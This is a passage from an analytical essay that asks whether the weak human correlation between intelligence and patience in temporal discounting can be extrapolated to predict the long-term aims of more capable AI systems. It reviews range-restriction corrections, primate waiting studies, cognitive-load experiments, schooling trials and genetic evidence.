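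It is not obvious which estimate of reliability to use. In Basile and Toplak (2015), *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, 99 university students made choices about both $100 and $10,000. The correlation between a student's patience for the small sum and for the large one was 0.46, 0.62 or 0.68, depending on how Basile and Toplak scored the same answers. Some of the mismatch may reflect a real difference in patience rather than measurement error, since a person can be impatient with $100 and patient with $10,000. Similarly, someone who has become more patient over a year will answer differently when retested, even without measurement error.

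High reliability within one sitting doesn't guarantee a good measure either. Participants' answers to Boyle and colleagues' seven questions were consistent, with an internal reliability of 0.86. But 110 of the 388 participants either always took the $10 or always waited, so the questions could not distinguish more patient people from less patient ones within either group.

Errors can also make the correlation look too large. A trainee truck driver who always prefers to wait for the $80 can err only by taking the earlier money, so any carelessness will look like impatience. If carelessness also lowers the trainee's IQ score, it will create a link between ability and patience where none exists. Burks and colleagues argue that errors alone would make low scorers' choices more scattered without shifting them in one direction, just as mistakes in addition do not make the sums too high on average.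 That is true only if errors are equally likely in both directions, which depends on the choices on offer and on what most people really want.

### Does ability predict time consistency?

Most of these studies cannot show whether a person discounts exponentially or hyperbolically, because they offered choices at only one delay. Dohmen and colleagues used a delay of a year, as did Falk and colleagues, and Boyle and colleagues used a month. Suppose someone thinks €130 in a year is exactly as good as €100 today. That person could be an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99928 per day, who will never reverse a preference, or a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.00082 per day, who may.

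Burks and colleagues used several delays and a formula with two parameters, known as the beta-delta or quasi-hyperbolic model. A reward of A today is worth A, and a reward of A in t days is worth

V = β × δ^t × A

The factor δ works like the discount factor γ, while β reduces the value of everything that arrives after today by the same proportion, however long the delay. When β is 1, the formula is exponential and the person is time-consistent. When β is below 1, the person has a present bias.

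A man with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.995 per day can have $60 today or $80 in 30 days. The $80 is worth 0.7 × 0.995^30 × 80, or $48.20, to him now, so he takes the $60. If both dates are a year later, β reduces both sums by the same proportion and drops out of the comparison. The $80 is then worth about 15 percent more to him than the $60, so he plans to wait, but he takes the $60 when the day comes.

Among the truck drivers, β had a correlation of 0.14 with IQ and 0.20 with the general score from all three tests. Drivers with higher scores therefore had slightly less present bias, but ability accounted for only 2 to 4 percent of the variation in β. The correlations with δ were almost the same. If intelligence made people patient mainly by helping them control their impulses, it should have been more strongly correlated with β than with δ, because impulses matter most when one of the rewards is available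 today.

Burks and colleagues also report that abler trainees chose more consistently. Consistency here means switching at most once, from taking the earlier payment to waiting, as the earlier payment in a list gets smaller. Trainees in the top quarter on the IQ test were about 15 percent more likely than those in the bottom quarter to meet this standard when choosing between earlier and later payments. A hyperbolic discounter with clear preferences would always meet it and still reverse her preferences as the dates approached.

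Even β is indirect evidence of time consistency, because Burks and colleagues calculated it from choices each trainee made in one session. A trainee who doubted that the later payments would arrive would look present-biased, even with stable preferences. In a direct test, people would choose between two dated payments and then choose again as the first date drew near. None of the studies in the table included such a test.

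Basile and Toplak found that the hyperbolic formula fitted their university students' choices better than the exponential one. University students are mostly of above-average ability, but this result doesn't establish that able people are inconsistent too, because a curve fitted to a group's average answers can mislead. Suppose one exponential discounter values a reward 50 percent less with each year of delay, and another values it 10 percent less. On average, the reward keeps 70 percent of its value after one year, 53 percent after two and 43 percent after three. The average falls by 30 percent in the first year, 24 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third, so it shows diminishing impatience even though both people are consistent.

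### Do patient people pursue long-term aims?

Choices about money predict some of what people do outside the laboratory. In almost every country in Falk and colleagues' survey, patient people were more likely to save and had more education. Keidel and colleagues cite studies in which people who discount steeply spend less time looking for a good job, have lower credit scores and default on loans more often.

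These results show that the questionnaires measure something real. But people can save, repay a loan or stay in education without having a distant goal, just as they can wait for $80 without one.

Questions about people's outlook are more relevant to long-term goals, but their links with patience are weak. In a study of 935 people that Keidel and colleagues describe, patience correlated at only 0.15 with a scale of future orientation, which measures how much people think about and plan for the future. The average correlation between patience and people's own ratings of their self-control was about the same. Yeh and colleagues found almost no correlation between patience and conscientiousness. Measures of patience can also predict different things from questions about outlook. *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity*, a 2026 meta-analysis, cites a study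 in which pathological gambling was related to discounting but not to people's reports of how much they focus on the future.

These correlations cannot be chained together. If ability correlates with patience at 0.23, and patience with future orientation at 0.15, the correlation between ability and future orientation could mathematically be anything from −0.93 to almost 1. If patience were the only connection between them, the correlation would be 0.23 × 0.15, or about 0.03. Finding out whether abler people have longer-term aims requires measuring those aims directly.

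The truck drivers offer a partial test of this kind, because Burks and colleagues could see who stayed in the job. Most trainees had borrowed the cost of their training from the company. It cancelled the debt after a year's service but demanded full payment from anyone who left earlier. More than half left within the year. IQ correlated at 0.18 with staying for at least six months, and trainees in the top quarter of IQ scores were about twice as likely to do so as those in the bottom quarter. Patience correlated much more weakly with staying, at 0.06 for β and 0.01 for δ.

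The planning game was a better predictor. In it, a trainee and a computer took turns adding one, two or three points to a total, and whoever reached 15 won. To play well, the trainee had to reason backwards from 15. When Burks and colleagues added scores from this game to their model of who left, the scores were a strong predictor and IQ became a weaker one. They suggest that good planners foresaw more accurately whether the job would suit them, and then did it better. Staying is an imperfect sign of commitment to a goal, because about a quarter of those who left had been dismissed and some of the others may have had good reasons to go. But the abler trainees in this group did stay longer, and their greater patience about money explains very little of that.

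## Can a correlation among people be extended beyond the human range?

A defender of the inference to AI can argue that the human correlation is weak, at 0.23, because it comes from a very narrow sample. People differ little in ability compared with all the minds that could exist, and a correlation usually shrinks when everyone in a study is much alike in one of the two traits. Statisticians call this range restriction. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter on the problem, gives an example from two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The scores of people who took both correlated at 0.66, but the correlation was only 0.43 among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

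Ability and patience might likewise be closely linked across minds in general, and the link might look weak among people only because even the most and least able people are close together in ability. In that case, Bostrom's remark that human minds form a tight cluster would support the inference, though it seemed to count against it.

### Correcting for a narrow range

Psychologists have a standard correction for range restriction, which R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* lists as Thorndike's Case 2. Let r be the correlation in the narrow group, and let u be the standard deviation of ability in the wide group divided by the standard deviation in the narrow one. The corrected correlation is

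r_c = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

When both traits are measured in human standard deviations, the variance in patience among people is 1. Of this, r² follows ability along a straight line and 1 − r² is scatter around the line. In a group whose ability is u times as spread out, the first part grows to u²r² and the second stays the same. Dividing the first part by the new total and taking the square root gives r_c.

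For r = 0.23 the results are striking:

| u | Corrected correlation | Share of variation in patience that follows ability | Chance that the abler of two minds is the more patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 33% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 58% | 78% |

If possible minds vary five times as much in ability as people do, the weak correlation of 0.23 among people becomes a strong one among possible minds. This is the best argument for extending the human figure, and it uses only one other number, the ratio of the two spreads in ability.

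Nobody knows that number. *Direct Selection* uses the example of a hypothetical sample from Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, whose members' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 15 for the American public, so u is 3. A psychologist who found a correlation of 0.23 in Mensa could correct it to 0.58 for the public, then check that estimate by testing the public. There is no representative sample of possible minds to test, and it isn't clear what would count as one.

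### What the correction leaves unchanged

In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, Dunbar and Linn (1991) illustrate the correction for range restriction with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores and job performance correlate at 0.60. When they keep only the top half on the test, the correlation falls to 0.398, and the correction formula raises it to 0.577. The line that best predicts performance from test scores stays the same throughout, so someone with a given score has the same expected performance whether or not the low scorers are in the sample.

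Among people, each extra standard deviation of ability goes with 0.23 standard deviations more patience, and the correction does not change this slope, whatever the value of u. If the line continues, a mind 10 standard deviations above the human average in ability has an expected patience 2.3 standard deviations above the human average. So even if the extrapolation works perfectly, it predicts a level of patience that about one in 100 people already reach. With the same scatter as among people, about one in 110 minds of such ability would still be less patient than the average person.

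The formula is exact only if the relation is a single straight line with equal scatter throughout, and the narrow group differs from the wide one only because its members were selected by ability.

The range restriction argument gets its high figures by widening the range of ability while keeping every other cause of patience within human limits. This makes its assumption of equal scatter hard to believe. People have similar brains, get hungry, and expect to live for some decades, all of which may affect how long they are willing to wait. Possible minds could differ in all these respects, which would add to the scatter in patience among minds of equal ability. If this scatter and the range of ability were both five times as wide as among people, the correlation across all minds would still be 0.23.

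The condition about selection fails for a similar reason, because humans were not selected from all possible minds for falling within a certain band of ability. Dunbar and Linn show that selection on a third trait can change the slope of the line as well as the correlation, even if that trait correlates with the test at 0.90.

Gross and Fleischman (1983) tested how much such failures matter in practice in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. They used six sets of real data from 913 schoolchildren, none of which had both a straight-line relationship and equal scatter. They selected children by various rules, applied the correction, and compared the result with the true correlation for all 913. When the rule did not rely on the test score alone, errors reached 37 percent of the true value even with 70 percent of the children still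 in the sample. The corrected figure was still usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. But in one data set, where the line grew steeper and the scatter narrowed at high scores, the correction overshot so far that the uncorrected figure was more accurate.

*An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range* found that the correction always improved the estimate when the correlation in the full group was between 0.60 and 0.80, but did not improve it when the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.25. Whether to trust a corrected figure of 0.76 for all minds therefore depends partly on the true correlation across all minds, which is what the correction was meant to estimate.

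### Three curves that look alike among people

Even a tight, reliable relation among people could bend outside the human range. Let x be ability and y expected patience, both in human standard deviations from the average, and compare three possible relations:

- a straight line, y = 0.23x
- a curve that levels off, y = 1.15 × tanh(x/5), where tanh is a function that rises almost straight at first and then flattens towards 1
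- a curve that reverses, y = 0.23x − 0.003x³

| Ability (x) | Straight line | Levels off | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IQ 115) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 (IQ 130) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 (IQ 145) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.11 | −0.70 |

A straight line, a curve that levels off and a curve that reverses could all give a correlation of 0.22 or 0.23 between ability and patience among people. At 10 standard deviations above average human ability, the straight line predicts more patience than 99 percent of people have, the levelling curve more than 87 percent, and the reversing curve more than 24 percent.

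No realistic study of people could tell these curves apart. Because individuals vary so much, researchers would need about 7,000 people with an IQ of 130 to detect that either bending curve falls below the line at that point. They would need about four million people with that IQ to tell the two bending curves from each other. The Human Connectome Project sample of 1,206 adults, one of the best in this field, would include about 27 people above an IQ of 130 if its members were typical of the population.

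Bends of this kind are plausible. Gross and Fleischman cite an observation that the line relating a test to what it predicts often flattens at extreme scores. The correlation could even reverse if very able agents had better uses for money. Someone who can turn $50 into $100 within sixty days should take $50 today over $80 later, and would look impatient on a questionnaire.

The IQ scale adds to the uncertainty. Test-makers set scores by ranking people and fitting the ranks to a bell curve, so a score of 250, or 10 standard deviations above the average, has no definite meaning. A relation that is a straight line on this scale could be a curve on another scale that ranks people in the same order.

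### Do larger-brained species wait longer?

Other animals offer a partial test, because species differ in mental ability far more than people do. In the usual experiment, an animal chooses between a little food now, such as two pellets, and about three times as much later. The experimenter adjusts the delay until the animal chooses each option equally often, and this delay is its waiting time. A table compiled in *Self-control* (Suter, Radford and Houston, 2026) lists average waiting times of 8 seconds for cotton-top tamarins, 15 for a black lemur, 74 for bonobos and 123 for chimpanzees.

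Apes are both cleverer and much bigger than tamarins, so either difference could explain this ranking. Stevens (2014), in *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice*, compared 13 primate species to find out what predicts their waiting times. He had no reliable measure of general cognitive ability for all of them, so he used brain size instead. Waiting time had a correlation of −0.06 with brain size relative to body size, and 0.85 with a combined score for body size.

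That score included absolute brain size along with body mass, lifespan and the area the animals range over. The four correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.98, so Stevens could not test absolute brain size separately. His data fit equally well with bigger brains or bigger bodies making primates patient. Thirteen species are also too few to rule out a role for relative brain size. The 95 percent confidence interval for its correlation with waiting time runs from −0.59 to 0.51, which includes the human figure of 0.23.

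Stevens thinks metabolism is a likely explanation, because small animals burn energy quickly for their size and may need food too urgently to wait. Suter and colleagues also explain long waits by metabolism but conclude nearly the opposite, that waiting time rises with the total energy an animal uses.

In their model, an animal tries to gain as much energy per second as it can. Suppose the small reward takes 10 seconds to eat, and the large one has three times as much food and takes 20 seconds. If we ignore the energy the animal burns, the large reward is better only when the delay is under 10 seconds, because three portions in 30 seconds is the same rate as one portion in 10. But eating burns more energy than sitting still, and an animal that keeps taking the small reward spends all its time eating. The extra energy burned is greater for heavier animals, so they should be willing to wait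 longer. With one choice of settings, the break-even delay is 11 seconds for a black lemur, 49 for a bonobo and 94 for a chimpanzee.

The model orders these three correctly, but Suter and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain the data from tamarins and marmosets. It also fails for the largest apes. With the same settings, it predicts that a 121-kilogram gorilla would never take the small reward, however long the delay, whereas gorillas waited only 44 seconds on average. The metabolic explanations are therefore unproven, but either would lead large animals to wait a long time even if intelligence played no part.

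Feeding habits seem to matter too. Common marmosets wait nearly twice as long as the closely related tamarins. Stevens points out that marmosets gnaw tree bark and wait for sap to ooze out, while tamarins snatch insects. Chimpanzees wait longer than bonobos and also hunt more, with hunts lasting 21 minutes on average. Explaining these differences in waiting does not require a difference in general intelligence.

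The measurements are also rough. Brown capuchins waited 22 seconds on average in one study and 81 in another, although the large reward was three times the small one in both. And animals wait for seconds or minutes, while people in discounting studies choose between dates that are weeks or years apart. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, gave 63 students in Shanghai both kinds of choice. In one task, modelled on those used with animals, the students learned what different tones meant and then sat through delays of seconds to earn coins. In another, they read offers of coins after a delay of days. Students who chose the later reward more often in the first task tended to do so in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.30, but their discount rates differed enormously between tasks. Tests with short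 delays can thus give some idea of who is more patient than whom, but they don't allow a chimpanzee's wait of two minutes to be compared on the same scale with a student's wait of two months.

### Resisting an impulse is not the same as waiting

In the largest comparison of species, *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species, including non-primates. They found that absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success on tests of self-control, and that it explained considerably more of the differences between species than brain volume adjusted for body mass. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but social group size was not a strong predictor.

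Neither of the two tasks involved waiting for a larger reward. In one, an animal learned that food was always in a certain place, saw the experimenter move it, and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to take food from the open side of an opaque cylinder. When the experimenter replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, the animal had to keep reaching round the side instead of bumping into the front. The 2015 article *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the database but denies that it sheds light on the evolution of self-control. An animal that reaches round the cylinder gets the food at once, so its success is not evidence about its discount rate.

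The link with brain size is also less general than the total of 36 species suggests. The 2025 reanalysis *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* points out that MacLean and colleagues found a significant correlation in monkeys and apes but none in the other mammals. Birds also fit the pattern poorly. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task, with far smaller brains. Raw brain size may therefore be a poor guide to self-control when the brains being compared are organized differently, and AI systems do not have brains.

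Comparing individuals within a species avoids the problem of body size. Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees a set of tests, such as judging quantities and following another's gaze, and calculated a general intelligence score for each. They also used a task to measure how often each chimpanzee chose to wait for a delayed reward and how well it kept waiting after making that choice. Intelligence was more closely related to how well the chimpanzees kept waiting than to how often they chose to wait.

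The chimpanzee result is the best evidence here that the human pattern extends to other species. *Waiting for a better possibility* (Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton, 2022) adds that earlier research found a link between self-control and intelligence in cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. This makes the link less likely to be a result of human schooling or culture. But the chimpanzee result concerns the ability to carry out a choice more than the preference behind it. A clever chimpanzee may be better at ignoring the food in front of it without valuing the later reward more than other chimpanzees do. The equivalent in an AI system would be skill at sticking to a task, not a long-term goal.

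### Comparing individuals and improving one of them

All this evidence compares different people, animals or species, but those who worry about advanced AI want to know what happens to a system's aims when developers make it more capable.

Three pupils might have ability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and matching patience scores of 1, 2 and 3, because the families that encouraged study also taught thrift. If a tutor then raises everyone's ability by one point without changing their patience, the correlation between ability and patience stays perfect, but nobody has become more patient. The relationship within one person can even be the opposite of the correlation among people. Strong chess players choose moves faster than beginners and choose better ones, but a player who decides to move twice as fast will usually play worse.

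General intelligence is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from a pattern in test scores instead of observing directly. The pattern is that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argue that such a pattern describes differences between people, and that it takes separate evidence to show that the same quantity is at work inside any single person. If they are right, "raising general intelligence" in one mind may not refer to a definite change, let alone one with a known effect on patience.

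A defender might answer that a new AI model is more like a new pupil than an improved one, since developers often train it from scratch. A comparison between individuals would then be the right kind of evidence, but the individuals should be AI models rather than people. Researchers can test those models directly by giving them choices between sooner and later rewards.

### The extrapolator's circle

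The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the underlying difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. To apply a finding from one population to another, researchers need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But to establish this, they must already know a good deal about the second population, perhaps so much that they no longer need the finding from the first.

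Researchers can test how patient an existing AI model is, so they don't need human data to find out. The human correlation would be most useful for predicting systems that don't exist yet, but nobody can check whether those systems will resemble people in the relevant ways. Existing models are probably a better basis for these predictions than people are, because developers are likely to build future systems with methods closer to those used for existing models than to the processes that shape people.

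Steel thinks that researchers can sometimes escape the circle by studying how a cause produces its effect. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Toxicologists can compare how the livers of rats, mice and people process the poison, concentrating on the stages where the species are likely to differ. This lets them judge which animal is the better guide to humans without already knowing the human cancer rate. To use the same method for patience, researchers would first have to find out why more able people are more patient, and then look for the same causes in AI systems.

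## Does ability make people patient, or is it the other way round?

Ability and patience could go together in people because ability makes them patient, because patience helps them do well on tests, or because something else, such as good schooling, improves both. Each of these explanations may account for part of the correlation of 0.23. A link that came from family background would be no evidence about AI systems, which aren't raised in families, but one that came from a general capacity to plan might also appear in them.

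The most direct test would be to make people more intelligent and see whether they became more patient. Researchers have no reliable way to do that, so they have looked for brain activity that correlates with both traits, overloaded people's minds for a few minutes, and trained people's memories.

### Does planning capacity make people patient?

To choose well between $1,000 now and $4,000 in ten years, a person has to keep both sums and both dates in mind while thinking about how they could use each sum. This takes working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. In *Individual differences in delay discounting*, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues (2008) tested whether working memory explains the link between intelligence and patience. They gave 103 healthy adults imaginary choices about money, tests of intelligence and working memory, and further memory tasks in a brain scanner.

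People with better working memories were more patient, but working memory didn't help predict patience once general intelligence was taken into account. Whatever connects working memory with patience therefore seems to be part of what intelligence tests measure. People whose scans showed more activity in the left anterior prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, during the memory tasks tended to be more intelligent (a correlation of 0.26) and more patient (0.40). If the correlation between intelligence and patience in this group was the usual 0.23, activity in this region would account for about 0.09 of it, or two-fifths.

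*Why Delaying Gratification is Smart*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release about the study, reports the researchers' interpretation that the region helps people combine different pieces of information. This may help them solve complex problems, which would raise their test scores, and keep several goals in mind at once, which would help them wait.

That would be the kind of general planning capacity that might carry over to AI, but the evidence for it is thin. With 103 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.26 runs from 0.07 to 0.43. Only this region showed the pattern, and picking the best of several regions tends to exaggerate the result. The scans also can't establish causation, because the correlations would look the same if years of education had increased the brain activity, the test scores and the patience.

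Other evidence counts against the idea that mental control makes able people patient. If it did, tests of mental control should be among the best predictors of patience, but in Yeh and colleagues' study they were among the worst. Thorpe and colleagues also estimated a genetic correlation of 0.39 between patience and intelligence, but only 0.16 between patience and executive function, the set of abilities people use to control their attention and actions.

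### What happens when people have less capacity to spare?

Researchers can temporarily reduce someone's available mental capacity by giving them something else to think about. Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, asked people to memorise a number of either one or eight digits while they made economic choices. People did worse at maths and were more impatient about money when they had eight digits to remember. Much of the effect came from those whose maths suffered most.

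Deck and Jahedi compared the same people with and without the extra mental load, so differences in schooling or upbringing cannot explain the change. This is the best evidence that a lack of mental capacity can itself make choices less patient. But the load did not make people more impatient about consumer goods or more likely to choose an unhealthy snack. If it had made them care less about the future in general, it should have affected those choices too. Money may be different because comparing two sums at two dates takes arithmetic, and someone too busy to do it may just take the earlier payment. The load also made people more averse to risk, which could have put them off a later payment that might never arrive.

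A distracted person may also answer more carelessly. This can make someone who usually prefers to wait look impatient, as might have happened with the truck drivers, but it makes someone who seldom waits look more patient. A man who would normally choose to wait in two questions out of ten will do so in 2.9 on average if he answers three of them at random. To rule out carelessness, researchers need to check that people who were impatient to begin with also become more impatient when distracted.

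Working-memory training tries to increase people's mental capacity. In an early trial, 27 adults in treatment for stimulant use received either the training or a control version of it. Afterwards, the trained group discounted delayed rewards less, while the control group did not change. However, the training had no effect on the other cognitive tests. With so little sign that the trained group's ability had grown, it is hard to conclude that greater ability made them more patient.

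In *Working Memory Training Improves Alcohol Users’ Episodic Future Thinking*, Snider, Deshpande and colleagues report that working memory training helped people dependent on alcohol to picture events in their own future, an ability called episodic future thinking. This suggests another way training might affect patience, since a reward may be easier to wait for if someone can picture it clearly. But people with addictions tend to discount future rewards unusually steeply, so they have more room to improve than most people. The results may not apply to healthy adults, let alone to people of above-average ability.

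### Do patient people just try harder on tests?

An intelligence test is long and sometimes dull, and it offers most people no immediate reward. A patient person may put more effort into it and get a higher score without being any more able. A 2011 meta-analysis by Angela Duckworth, Patrick Quinn and Donald Lynam strongly supports this idea. In the experiments they analyzed, researchers rewarded people for doing well, which raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points.

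They retracted the paper in May 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), their data included a 1978 study by the psychologist Stephen Breuning, which reported that prizes such as record albums and portable radios improved children's scores. A federal investigation concluded in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other work, and the journal that published the 1978 study withdrew it in December 2024. Without that study, the average effect of rewards was smaller, and there were strong signs that journals had favoured positive results. After Duckworth, Quinn and Lynam adjusted for this bias, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The other half of their paper, which followed people over time, needed no correction.

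The adjusted estimate was 0.16 standard deviations. According to the 2025 article *Is trying harder enough*, randomised trials that Bates and Gignac published in 2022 gave almost the same figure, 0.17, or about 2.5 IQ points. Larger payments did not have larger effects.

*Is trying harder enough* examines whether effort makes any difference. In its first study, 393 adults rated their effort before and after a 90-second reasoning test. The later ratings correlated with scores at 0.24, but the earlier ones at only 0.03. People who felt they had done well probably concluded that they had tried hard.

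In the next study, 500 adults took two versions of a test about folded paper. Before the second version, a random half learned they would earn £2 for beating their first score. The offer increased the effort they intended to make, but for each standard deviation of extra effort, scores rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a repeat with 1,237 adults, the rise was 0.27 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62.

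The article concludes that effort does not raise scores, but the interval reaches 0.62, so a sizeable effect is still possible. The participants may also have already been trying close to their hardest. After the first test, before anyone mentioned the £2, those in the smaller experiment rated their effort at about 21 out of 25. The results may not hold for people who are barely trying, such as bored schoolchildren.

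Even so, effort on the test is unlikely to explain most of the link between ability and patience. If each standard deviation of effort raised scores by 0.62 standard deviations, patience would have to correlate with effort at 0.37 to produce the full correlation of 0.23. Patience correlates at only about 0.15 with people's ratings of their own self-control. If its correlation with effort is similar, effort would account for at most 0.09 of the 0.23.

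### Does patience lead people to learn more?

Patience may have a slower effect on ability. A patient child might do more homework and stay at school longer, and so score higher years later. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Economic Preferences Predict Higher-Education Choices* that people's attitudes to time and risk predict what they choose to study after school, which supports part of this chain.

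The most famous evidence comes from the marshmallow test, in which a researcher leaves a young child alone with a treat and promises a better reward if the child waits. In 1990 Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Philip Peake reported that children who waited longer did considerably better in adolescence, at school and in their social and emotional behaviour.

In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) looked for the same pattern in newer data, focusing on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute a child waited at age four predicted academic achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15. This correlation was half the size of the original one, and it shrank by another two-thirds when they controlled for family background, the home environment and the child's early cognitive ability. Most of the patient children's advantage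 therefore seems to come from differences that already existed at age four.

Other researchers reached a more favourable view from the same data. *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, whose methods were set in advance, found that waiting predicted three of five adolescent outcomes when analysed as in the original studies. The two papers disagree less than the second one's title suggests, because waiting can predict how a child will do later without causing it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, Watts predicts that teaching children to wait, without improving their broader abilities, "will probably have very small effects on later outcomes".

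Alan and Ertac (2017), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, taught children to wait. They randomly chose which of 37 state primary schools in Istanbul would offer a course on thinking ahead. Teachers gave the course to children of about nine for at least two hours a week over eight weeks. In one lesson, the class read about a girl who wants a bicycle but keeps seeing other things to buy. A time machine shows her one future in which she saved her money and another in which she didn't.

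Alan and Ertac measured patience with real gifts. In one task, each child divided five tokens between gifts today and gifts in a week, and each token saved earned interest. When the interest rate was 25 percent, children in the other schools took 2.02 tokens' worth of gifts immediately, on average, and children who had taken the course took 0.46 fewer, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. Almost three years after the first classes took the course, the children had moved on to new schools and teachers, but those who had taken it were still more patient in choices with a two-week delay, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

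If patience leads to learning, these children should also have got better marks. Their average marks in core subjects rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05 standard deviations. But even if patience were the sole reason for the link with ability, we would expect a rise of only about 0.06 (0.27 × 0.23), assuming that marks follow ability closely. The observed rise is consistent with both that prediction and no effect. Alan and Ertac would have needed about 25 times as many schools to have a good chance of telling the two apart.

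The course also shows that a gain in patience can be narrow. It made the children more willing to wait for gifts, but not more time-consistent. A year or so later, they were about 10 percentage points less likely to get a low mark for behaviour. But in the final follow-up, their answers to questions about how far they looked ahead were no different from other children's, so there was no sign that they had acquired longer-term aims.

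### Does schooling improve both?

Schools are partly meant to improve the skills that cognitive tests measure. If they also make people more patient, schooling could produce the link between ability and patience even if neither affects the other. This is hard to test because patient people may choose to stay in education longer, so researchers look for cases where chance or the law determined how long people stayed.

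A public college in Mexico City admits students by lottery. Perez-Arce (2017), in *The effect of education on time preferences*, surveyed applicants almost two years after the draw. Those who had got more education because they won a place were more patient on average. Kunt Šimunović (2024), in *Education increases patience*, reached the same conclusion by studying a reform that raised compulsory schooling in Turkey from five years to eight. The choices in Perez-Arce's survey were hypothetical, so some students may only have learned which answer sounds sensible. Still, the two studies used quite different methods and both found that education makes people's answers more patient.

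Short courses have less effect. Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2022), in *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention*, combined nine randomised trials of courses that lasted one to 16 hours and were mostly about money. On average, the courses reduced impatience by 0.08 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. The effects were larger for younger students, and age explained most of the difference between the trials. Kaiser and colleagues then ran their own trial of a one-day financial course in Uganda, with 1,217 people aged 16 to 82. Fifteen months later, the young people who had been offered the course were clearly more patient, but the adults were not.

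One of the nine trials had almost the opposite result to the one in Istanbul. Lührmann and colleagues gave German teenagers a four-and-a-half-hour financial course, which made their choices more time-consistent but no more patient. The effect seems to depend on what the lessons teach.

The Istanbul course at first affected strong and weak students alike, but by the last follow-up the effect remained only among those who had been doing well academically at the start. Alan and Ertac treat this result as suggestive because it comes from comparing subgroups. If the difference is real, ability may contribute to patience by helping people retain what they learn about waiting.

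Differences in the length of schooling cannot fully explain the link between ability and patience. Among the Istanbul children who had not taken the course, those who scored higher on a non-verbal reasoning test were more patient, although all of them had spent about the same time at school. The chimpanzee results also suggest that schooling is not the whole explanation. So do Yeh and colleagues' data, in which controlling for income and education reduced the average correlation by only a third.

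### Do the same genes influence both?

Keidel and colleagues report that, in twin studies, genes account for roughly half of the differences in patience between people. The genetic correlation between patience and intelligence does not establish a common cause, because it would also appear if genes directly affected only ability and ability then made people patient, or if they directly affected only patience and patient people then learned more.

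A genetic correlation could also arise if patient people often have children with clever people, because the children would tend to inherit variants for both traits, even if no single variant affects both. Thorpe and colleagues mention this possibility and say that their analyses do not address causality.

Thorpe and colleagues did show that patience is not simply intelligence. Patience had genetic links with 70 other traits they examined, from smoking to sleep. When they statistically removed the genetic influences that patience shares with intelligence, education and executive function, 19 of those links remained. Removing the influences shared with education made the largest difference. This may be partly because the data on education came from the largest study, but they also suggest that a long education requires patience.

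Genes associated with education are also associated with patience in children too young to choose how long to study. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* examined several thousand American children aged about ten, using genetic scores derived from studies of adults. The scores for discounting and for years of education were both associated with how steeply the children discounted delayed rewards. However, children get both their genes and their upbringing from their parents, so upbringing may account for some of this association.

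### What would each explanation predict for AI?

| Explanation of the human link | Evidence in people | Prediction for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Planning capacity makes people patient | Mixed: load makes people impatient about money but not about goods | More capable systems wait more often, at least up to a point |
| Patient people try harder on tests | Weak: extra effort raises scores little | None |
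| Patient people learn more | Plausible, but no trial has been large enough | None, because developers decide how long a system trains |
| Schooling improves both | Good evidence that it increases patience | Patience depends on what the training teaches |
| Family background improves both | Explains much of what the marshmallow test predicts | None |
| The same genes influence both | Clear overlap, unknown cause | None, unless one feature of a system's design affects both |

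Only the first explanation implies that capability by itself would make an AI system more patient. Researchers can test that explanation on a single AI model. If it is correct, the model should choose the larger, later reward more often when it has room to reason before answering, and less often when it has to work on something else at the same time.

The effect might not continue far beyond human ability. In Deck and Jahedi's experiments, much of the extra impatience came from the people whose thinking suffered most under the load, while others coped fairly well with remembering eight digits. A system that can already compare two rewards easily may gain no more patience from further capacity, although better planning might still help in other ways, such as by making later rewards easier to forecast. The ability to compare rewards also would not give a system anything to want in the distant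 future.

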